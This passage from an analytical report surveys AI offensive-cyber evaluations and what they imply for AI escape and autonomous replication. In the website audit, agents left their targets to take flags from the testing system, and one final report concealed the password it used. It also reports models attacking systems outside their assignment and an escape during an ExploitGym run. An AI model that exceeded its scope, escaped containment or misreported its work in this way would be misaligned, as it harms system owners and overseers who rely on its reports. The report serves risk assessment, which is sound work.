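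GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, within months of the benchmark's publication. That score means it took full control of every bug. Lower scores are harder to interpret because the public leaderboard, as Epoch AI explains, averages the share of checkpoints that a model passes. A model that scores 78.5% may have taken full control of fewer than 78.5% of the bugs.

OpenAI recognized that the perfect score might reflect contamination. All 41 bugs were public, so a model might have seen them, or descriptions of how to exploit them, in its training data. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The limit of 300 rounds lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% with looser limits.

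The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure memorisation alone. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 new flaws may not permit full control, so the highest possible score is unknown, and the new flaws may also be harder in other ways. Other evidence suggests that models do much more than recite memorised exploits. Lee and Brumley's grading system changes details of the target between checks, so an exploit with values copied from an old write-up fails. They saw agents recalling general techniques, much as a human expert would, and reasoning from the fix. During OpenAI's test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have learned from published reports.

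CyberGym checked for contamination by comparing each model's scores on flaws from before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.1% on the newer ones, but GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The paper reported no strong evidence of an effect, though contamination could still explain some of GPT-4.1's drop. The models of 2026 have also had much more published security research to learn from.

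How much contamination matters depends on the danger. A model that only remembers how to exploit old bugs could still spread among computers that haven't been updated, so its score on old bugs is relevant to autonomous replication. Its score on recent bugs should usually matter more for escape from a leading AI developer, provided the developer keeps its own software up to date.

### Real systems with no planted flaw

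FrontierCyber avoids much of the contamination problem by using current products, including phones, databases and online services, with their normal protections in place. The testing company Irregular sets a goal, such as obtaining protected data, and does not tell the model where to look. Success can require exploiting a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) or getting a known one to work in a realistic configuration.

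In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

These figures show a large improvement, but the difficulty labels look unreliable. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well at all three levels. Human experts' expectations evidently don't quite match what is hard for models. No model has solved an Elite challenge, but it is risky to read much into this, because the next model might solve several before mastering the Medium ones.

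The set of challenges also changes over time, so only scores from the same version are worth comparing. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10%, compared with 15% in the later report.

FrontierCyber is not always black-box either. In one challenge, Irregular told Sol to run code outside a sandbox whose source code was public. Sol found a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began, determined that the installed version still lacked it, and had a working exploit within five hours of the fix. Users received the corrected version four days later. This result is one of the closest to an escape in this section, although the model was following instructions. It also shows that a defender can be exposed even when a fix exists.

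The evidence on the best-protected targets conflicts. Irregular reports that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI, which gave Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity, reports that in expert-led assessments the model found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built complete exploit chains for both. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser example, for instance, the testers had disabled one layer of protection, so Astra's exploit would not have been enough for a complete attack on an ordinary user. The experts in OpenAI's assessments may also have chosen more promising targets or been better at getting the model to use its abilities. Whatever the explanation, Irregular's negative result offers little reassurance about what Astra can do when experts use it.

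Irregular also ran 22 smaller tasks, on which related skills improved at different rates. From Sol to Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94% to 100% at attacking simulated networks, but only from 51% to 52% at evading detection by security tools. In Irregular's earlier report, GPT-5.5 had scored 54% on evasion and Sol 56%, so this skill appears to have stayed about the same across the three models.

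Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It had a perfect average in the two areas other than evasion, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the earlier report. The sample is small and Irregular may have altered some tasks between the reports, but there is no sign that evasion is improving along with exploitation. Forecasters of replication therefore should not infer evasion skill from an exploitation score.

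A model's skill at finding flaws can also differ from its skill at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but remains substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking and attributes its skill to general progress. That fits the idea that hacking and replication draw on the same general abilities, though the uneven results suggest that general progress does not improve all hacking skills equally.

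### What happened on 54 websites

The clearest black-box evidence comes from an audit of agents attacking websites, presented in August 2026 by Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery. The agents had no source code or hints and were in effect told to hack the site. Koyalwar started with 60 websites and discarded six that did not work. According to ProjectDiscovery, the research covered 189 runs over six weeks. Koyalwar wanted to read what the agents had done instead of relying on the share of targets they solved.

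Four open-weight models together solved 52 of the 54 targets, and Kimi K3 alone solved 45, at a cost of about $24 for the whole set. Anthropic's models, up to Opus 4.8, together solved 48. Koyalwar considers the difference between the two groups too small to mean anything, because changes to the test software moved the results by more than that. For replication, the important point is that models anyone can download are already competent at black-box hacking of websites.

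The agents tended to guess the type of flaw from its appearance, usually correctly, and seldom worked through a site methodically. Koyalwar read the records of 54 failures (not the same as the 54 targets) and found only one in which the agent had failed to discover the flaw. In 46 others, it had targeted the right flaw but could not complete the attack. One agent worked out the entire attack but failed because of a formatting error. Another read the correct address of a machine and then contacted the wrong one 24 times in a row.

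Agents in 2023 made similar mistakes, forming sensible plans but failing to carry them out. If a model already knows what to do, more reliable execution could quickly raise its score and would also help it set up and maintain copies of itself. Koyalwar notes that some of these models might have succeeded with more attempts or a larger budget. Two methods of separating inability from bad luck gave results that differed by a factor of five, so the solve rates are best read as a minimum.

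Successes were no easier to interpret, because a plain success rate doesn't distinguish solves that used an exploit from those that didn't. Half of the solves departed from the intended path. Some agents found a different exploit, which is arguably more impressive than finding the planned one. But in six challenges, agents got the flag without any exploit, in one case after an ordinary purchase.

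In other runs, the agent left the target and took the flag from the testing system around it. Where Koyalwar checked for this, about a quarter of runs had got the flag by an unintended route. In one of them, the agent's final report described a normal solution and left out the password it had come across and used. Nobody had told the agents that the testing system was off limits, and Koyalwar found that they had always concluded it was part of the challenge before leaving the target. This happened most often when a task was impossible.

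Koyalwar treats this as a fault in the tests rather than a failure of containment, which seems right for these cases. But the behaviour is close to what people fear in an escape. The agent cannot reach its goal by the expected route, so it finds another system within reach and uses it. A success rate counts this as a success and does not show how the agent got there.

### Hacking without a life of its own

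Even a perfect exploitation benchmark would measure the skill in isolation. The testers provide the computer, pay for the model's running costs and choose the target. In ExploitGym, an agent that crashes its target can ask for a fresh one. In ExploitBench, it can make unlimited attempts without alerting anybody. On a stranger's network, each failed attempt might alert a security team. Lee and Brumley warn against treating their scores as real-world attack success rates. Their tests do not cover hiding from security software, keeping access after the break-in, or whether an exploit still works on a slightly different target.

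Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes somewhat closer to testing sustained operation. It consists of long attack scenarios in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from setbacks, and its purpose is similar to that of AISI's simulated company networks. Average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, and Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular had described Sol as unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish, and had found that it performed worse on tasks requiring consistent reasoning over a long period. The improvement is therefore more informative about autonomy than a gain of a few points on an exploit test. However, the scenarios end when the attack does, so the agent never has to support itself.

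A model that is better at hacking can also be less inclined to attack systems outside its assignment. After the July 2026 escape, which happened during an ExploitGym run, OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test of this inclination. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked systems outside its assignment in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra is much the better hacker, so ranking the two models by hacking skill would have wrongly predicted which was more likely to attack. OpenAI attributes the difference to better alignment training. Astra may also have sometimes recognised the set-up as a test, in which case it might behave differently in ordinary work.

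## Simulated company networks: the cyber range results

AISI built its cyber ranges to test whole attacks instead of single exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level hacking puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack joins dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles but took over a whole simulated company network in three attempts out of ten.

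### How AISI builds and scores a range

That network, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. In an earlier paper, AISI estimated 14 hours, so these human times are rough. The other early range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and imitates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route for it to find.

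AISI runs each model several times, usually ten for the newest ones, and counts the steps it completes before it reaches a token limit, usually 10 million or 100 million per attempt. Tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes, and their number serves as a measure of how much computing the agent has used. AISI reports the average number of steps and the number of complete takeovers.

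A multi-step attack is closer to autonomy than a single exploit because the agent, rather than a person, has to choose each task, notice dead ends, and decide what to try instead. The agent also has to keep track of what it has learned, since a password from one machine may be useless until the agent reaches another machine hours later.

The early ranges are still much easier than a real network. Each has a planted route, so a solution always exists. Nobody defends the network, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off security alerts.

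### From two steps to a complete takeover

Scores on The Last Ones rose over about 18 months before any model finished it.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
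| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Step counts can make a model look closer to a takeover than it is. The best single attempt up to February 2026 reached step 22, more than two thirds of the way down the list. But AISI estimated that an expert would reach that step in about six hours and need 14 for the whole takeover, so more than half of the work remained. Even so, the first complete takeover came about two months later.

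If three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the average over all ten was 22, the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. That is only a little past halfway and a long way from the takeover.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint of the same model, saved further on in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version achieved six complete takeovers in ten attempts, up from three in ten for the first version. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, that increase would require reliability at each step to rise only from about 96% to 98%, so the underlying improvement may have been small. With so few attempts, the difference could even have been luck, although the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version never did. AISI concludes that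 a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. A warning system that tests each model only once, at launch, could miss such a change.

Cooling Tower looked much harder at first. The best models of early 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no attempt got beyond three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed, but it got stuck among the office computers, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

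Later evidence also suggests that unfamiliar industrial equipment is not much of a barrier. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory with physical equipment. The models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they started from a compromised machine at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The perfect score may mean that the scenarios were easy, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells cyber defence. But the models had to learn how unfamiliar systems worked and adapt when blocked, which is the part of the test most relevant to black-box skill.

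### The effect of the token budget

Testers used to be able to stop an agent early without missing much, because many models soon stopped improving when they lost track of their progress or could not recover from a failure. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The Decoder describes the same change on The Last Ones, where GPT-4o's curve flattens early while those of the newest models climb steeply past a million tokens.

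On the ranges, the gain is roughly log-linear, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps:

average steps ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

*a* is a constant for each model, and *b* is the number of steps added by each doubling of tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to 16 at 100 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added nearly two steps on average. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, but takes five times as many extra tokens.

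At that rate, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, and it might never get there, because the later steps are harder. With the same 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, about the same gain as Opus 4.6 would get from ten times as many tokens.

A low hacking score may therefore mean only that the testers stopped too soon, which is a problem for anyone using these scores as a warning. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI saw no plateau in performance on the ranges even at 100 million tokens, so those scores are also minimums. Someone misusing a model can get the extra performance without technical skill by paying for more tokens.

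An agent running without human help would have to earn or steal its computing power. A model that needs 100 million tokens to take over one network may be dangerous when someone pays to run it, but still too expensive to support itself.

For autonomy, the disappearance of the plateau probably matters more than any particular score. An agent that keeps making progress over tens of millions of tokens has some of the stamina it would need to maintain its own copies. AISI's agents used a tool that condensed their history so they could work for longer, and AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from such tools and how much from the models. Results from METR also suggest that extra tokens may not help as much on every kind of software task. Stamina in hacking is therefore some evidence of stamina in running servers, but researchers would have to test that separately.

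### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another. Its hardest replacement so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, helped review the design. The network has separately administered sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines.

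AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could discover and exploit an attack path on their own in a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The agents started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI gave them nothing except one objective, administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

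On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

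After twelve successes in a row, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. The count of 11 for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, so its result is overstated if any of them stopped because the model was stuck. Neither point makes much difference to the contrast with Sol. A bigger token budget does not explain the success either, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used fewer tokens than AISI had allowed for each attempt on The Last Ones.

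AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, says that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built tools or repaired broken ones. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range.

This is good evidence of black-box skill, because the agents had to learn by experiment what they might otherwise have learned from source code. Toolmaking also matters for autonomy, because an agent that copied itself to a stranger's machine might not find the tools its operators had given it. If it could make replacements, it would have less need to bring those tools along.

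Of the published range tests in the AISI series, Zero Energy comes closest to testing what a model could do to a network it has never seen. The agents had no design documents, login or hints, and nobody could promise them that a solution existed, though they may have assumed that one did. However, only the network's arrangement was unfamiliar. It ran Windows, which features in a great deal of published security research, so the models presumably already knew a lot about how its parts usually behave. An agent attacking a real company would have much the same advantage.

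The result also shows that a range may give no early warning if evaluators count only complete takeovers. From Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 15% to 38% on Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, but from zero to 100% on Zero Energy. Success on a long chain of steps can jump like this when a model becomes somewhat more reliable at every step, or when it gets past a single obstacle that stopped its predecessor.

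The Last Ones gave more warning because AISI could count steps along the planted route, and the average number completed rose slowly for more than a year before the first takeover. A range with no planted route has no ready-made list of steps to count. Testers could still record how many machines or sections an agent entered, but different agents may take different paths, so their partial scores might not be comparable. Partial progress is therefore harder to measure on ranges that reproduce the black-box condition more faithfully.

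### How much the limits of the test matter

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and AISI considers that the Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical threshold by devising and carrying out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely matches that description. The test had several limits, which don't all bear on autonomous replication in the same way.

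AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. This matters a good deal for forecasts of misuse but very little for forecasts of replication, because a copy running outside the developer's systems would not be subject to the developer's filters.

The lack of active defenders is a much more serious limit. Zero Energy had automated security software, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A median run of 15 or 43 hours would give a competent security team a long time to notice that something is wrong. Irregular found that Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading security tools, succeeding about half the time. It is therefore quite possible that a model that always succeeds on an unwatched network would often fail against active defenders. This difference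 matters more for replication than for a single theft, because a thief who is discovered an hour after taking a file still has the file.

Real defences are patchy, though. Many organisations have no one watching their networks at night, and a replicating agent could choose the weakest targets. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The absence of AI defenders from the range may therefore be fairly realistic for now. Researchers have begun to add defenders to ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for example, puts a defending agent into the network with the attacker, and AISI has said that it plans to add active defences to its own ranges.

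AISI also disclosed that a misconfiguration in the range let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. This makes Zero Energy weaker evidence about whether agents can break in from outside, which is the first thing an agent would have to do to spread between organisations. The flaw matters less for what the test shows about escape from a developer's systems, because an agent there already starts on the inside.

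The mistake was in the equipment that held the simulation together, which makes it a little like the website tests in which agents took the flag from the testing system. Finding it still counts for something, because real networks are full of configuration errors, and a black-box attacker has to spot the ones that designers and reviewers have missed. Sol's failure is a better reason to trust the test. If Sol faced the same version of the range, it had the same opening and never reached the goal, so a good deal of difficult work must have remained. AISI could find out how much the mistake helped by correcting it and running the Astra models again.

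Some other differences from a real network may have made the task easier, and others harder. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. Since collecting credentials is a large part of most network attacks, this may have made the task noticeably easier. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. But the network was small and tidy, with no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that give intruders a way into many companies. It also lacked the cloud services that most organisations now rely on, so the result may not carry over to them. AISI adds that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could all have improved the scores, and the first two would be relevant to an agent acting alone.

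A model that fails on Zero Energy, a hardened network, may still be able to escape by exploiting a basic security lapse elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Failure on the hardest range is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't escape, though success is still a warning sign.

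### Which parts of replication a range exercises

*The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) describes a network attack as a series of stages. The attacker gathers information, gets in, establishes a stable presence, obtains credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and finally reaches the objective, typically control of the whole network. A replicating agent might need most of these stages, but a range stops when the attack is complete, before the agent has copied anything.

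| Part of replication | Do AISI's ranges test it? |
|---|---|
| Planning and changing course | Yes, over many hours |
| Obtaining credentials | Yes, though with some protections off in Zero Energy |
| Moving between machines | Yes |
| Keeping access after the break-in | Only until the goal is reached |
| Staying hidden from defenders | Hardly |
| Obtaining the model's weights | No |
| Finding or paying for suitable computers | No |
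| Installing a working copy and keeping it running | No |

The ranges provide their strongest evidence on planning. GPT-6 Astra pursued one goal for a median of 42.6 hours without a person correcting it, even though its first ideas kept failing. Agents had trouble carrying out their plans in 2023, but that problem has largely gone, at least in hacking. Replication might require weeks of work instead of two days, but agents are much closer to sustaining that than they were.

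The evidence for persistence is more doubtful, because the word has two meanings. In ordinary English it means not giving up, which the ranges test thoroughly. In computer security it means keeping access to a system after restarts, password changes and attempts at removal. An agent in a range needs to keep access only until it reaches the goal, and nobody tries to remove it, so even a clumsy foothold is enough. A high range score is therefore only weak evidence of the second kind of persistence, which autonomous replication requires.

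The skills of stealing credentials and moving through a network carry over more directly. An agent looking for computing power could use them to reach machines beyond those it first broke into. But most office computers cannot run a large model, and no AISI range requires the agent to look for machines that can.

Booz Allen argues that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, because the risk depends on the whole system of model, scaffold, tools and autonomy. Replication is also harder than range results suggest, because an agent would have to rebuild that whole system on a new machine to survive there. None of The Last Ones, Cooling Tower or Zero Energy tests whether it could.

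The best models are now almost certain to complete the break-in on unwatched networks of this kind, so better hacking can do little more to raise their chance of replicating there. It is much less certain how long an agent could remain on the network once defenders responded. A range could test this by running for another week after the takeover while a security team tries to remove the agent, and scoring how long the agent lasts.

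## What AI penetration testing costs and what it finds in the field

Once a model takes over a range on every attempt, its success rate cannot rise, but the cost of each success can still fall. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, but Constantin reports that the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The price of penetration testing might also indicate how much a model depends on people. Tests have been expensive because they take scarce experts many hours. If AI can do an authorised test cheaply and reliably, the work no longer requires those experts or close supervision. A replicating AI would also have to manage without expert help, so a lasting fall in price could be a sign of growing autonomy. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, reports that in June Paul Chichester, the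 NCSC's director of operations, described the latest models as "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" within the British government.

### What a success costs

The price of one attempt means little if most attempts fail. A better measure is

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds 25% of the time needs four attempts on average, so if each attempt costs $2, a success costs $8.

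Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* uses this measure. The two security companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real break-in, and tested three models from 2025 on them: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three solved the same nine. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success. On the other three, an attempt cost about $2 and succeeded 30% to 60% of the time, which works out at roughly $3 to $7 per success.

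No model solved the tenth website, so it has no cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol has no cost per success on Zero Energy for the same reason. No model had solved Zero Energy until the release of one that did so at a cost of $429 per success.

The price also depends on how much the testers narrow the search. When Wiz Research and Irregular gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the websites instead of one site, the agents jumped between sites and seldom followed a promising lead to the end. They found fewer flags, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. This ratio is a useful measure of black-box skill because it shows how much of the low price depended on somebody else choosing the target.

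Every completed run on Zero Energy succeeded, so the cost of a typical run there is close to the cost per success. Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 per hour to run, so nearly all of the saving came from finishing sooner. The fastest run cost about $50, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this was the best of 12 runs, not a typical result. The one GPT-6 Astra run that did not finish was cut short by an infrastructure fault, so excluding it does not understate that model's cost.

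A model that hardly tries can also have a low cost per success. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on 39 Cybench puzzles and capped spending on each attempt, usually at $2.10.

| Model | Success rate | Refused attempts (of 117) | Reported cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 |
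| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks like the best bargain only because it refused almost everything, and refusals cost very little. The true costs are probably about a third of those in the table, because Kassianik and colleagues ran each puzzle three times and seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds by the successes in one. They report a total of $64.58 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, more than twice what 39 attempts could have cost under its cap of $0.75 each.

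An average price also doesn't show how quickly costs rise with difficulty. When the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash rose from $0.80 to $2.10, its success rate went from 76.1% to 86.4%, but each extra success cost about four and a half times as much as the average success under the lower cap. The model also took about 145 actions per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. On a defended network, so many actions would increase the risk of detection, which the price does not include.

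### AI agents and professionals on a university network

Laboratory targets have a known flaw and a clear end point, which makes success easy to find and confirm. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that had neither. With permission, ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team gave every participant a student-level account, so this was a grey-box test.

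The professionals worked for about ten hours each. The team's own agent system, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. It has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models and a separate component that checks findings before submitting them. Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and potential harm.

One version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. The other version ran entirely on GPT-5 and came seventh. The first version's rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But each version ran only once, and the team considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

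The headline price of $18 an hour is for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues assumed for a professional. At the end of 2025, then, a buyer could not get an agent that was both cheap and as good as the best professionals.

The agents also raised more false alarms. Each version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid for the better version and six for the cheaper one, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But it found a flaw in an old server that every professional missed because their browsers would not open the page.

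To learn why ARTEMIS had missed certain flaws, the team gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had not known where to look. In Koyalwar's audit of single websites, by contrast, agents usually identified the right flaw and then failed to exploit it. The difference probably comes from the size of the target, since choosing where to look is a much bigger part of the job on 8,000 machines than on one website. An agent spreading across the internet would face that problem on an even larger scale.

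### The same hours at an expert's wage

The ARTEMIS figures let us compare prices directly, counting each reported finding as an attempt and each valid one as a success. If a professional costs $60 an hour and the cost of running ARTEMIS was spread evenly over time, ten hours of work cost $182 for the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, $590 for the better version and $600 for a professional.

The cheaper version reported 11 findings, at about $16.60 each. About 55% were valid, so each valid finding cost about $30. The last row of the table adds an assumed but reasonable cost, an hour of an expert's time to check each reported finding.

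| | Cheaper ARTEMIS | Better ARTEMIS | Average professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ten hours | $182 | $590 | $600 |
| Findings reported | 11 | 11 | 7.1 |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 |
| Cost with an hour's checking per report | $140 | $139 | $149 |

Excluding the cost of checking reports, the cheaper agent costs about a third as much per valid finding as a professional. Including that cost almost eliminates the agent's advantage, because a person spends as long checking a false alarm as a real flaw. If the client trusts the professional's reports and checks only the agent's, the professional is cheaper, at $87 per valid finding.

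The result depends heavily on the hourly rate. Lin and colleagues derived their $60 rate from an average American salary of about $125,000, and a consultancy would charge considerably more. The study paid each participant $2,000, or up to $200 an hour. At $200 an hour, a professional's valid findings would cost about $290 each, before the cost of checking them. The table also gives all findings equal weight, although the better version of ARTEMIS earned nearly twice as many severity points as the cheaper one.

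The agents' prices don't include human supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and IT staff approved some actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. Paying the watcher even $20 an hour would have more than doubled the running cost of the cheaper version. Despite the low price, the people responsible for the network judged that the agent still needed supervision.

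### AISI's review of its own cloud systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an authorised attack on a copy of the institute's research platform. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration errors. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. That attacker's position resembles that of an AI agent working inside a developer's systems.

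One model found a route of five independent steps from an ordinary account to other users' work and data, using less than £150 in tokens. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The detection systems matched those on the real platform. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, while a more advanced one correctly flagged some of the agents' behaviour.

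The £150 is perhaps the price in this section most relevant to escape, because nobody had planted the flaw and the organisation's own security staff had missed it. But it covers only tokens. One engineer working full-time for the two weeks would have cost more than the project's entire token bill, even at £15 an hour.

AISI compared three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported problems. In the second, an agent probed the running system by itself, and in the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Reading the source code took the least setup and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, and this method used the most human time overall. The other two methods both found the five-step route.

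An agent that probes a live system can see for itself whether an attack reaches the data. If it only reads code, it has to guess at flaws, and a person has to check them. Working directly against a live system is therefore better evidence of autonomy than producing a long list of suspected flaws, even if the list costs less per item.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger government pilot, in which teams from nine organisations used AI to examine the government's public source code for a month. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, but others were flaws that the organisations already knew about and had contained. Here too, the agents produced findings far faster than people could check them. The Centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, so one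 can learn little about any particular model from a low price for scanning code.

### Why people with chatbots gained so little

A large randomised trial seems at first to contradict all this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift, which is how much AI help improves people's results. AISI commissioned the study from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people of varying skill a set of hacking challenges, including three complete attack chains, and let half the participants use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

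Most of the gains in completing a whole chain were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, so AI may have mainly helped them get started.

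The result was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain from AI for novices on easy attacks. If half of the participants were novices, each group had only about 40 of them, and a gap of around 20 points could arise by chance.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The people in the first study had eight hours. The $20 figure may be slightly too low, because one model saved time and money by building on what another had left behind on a target.

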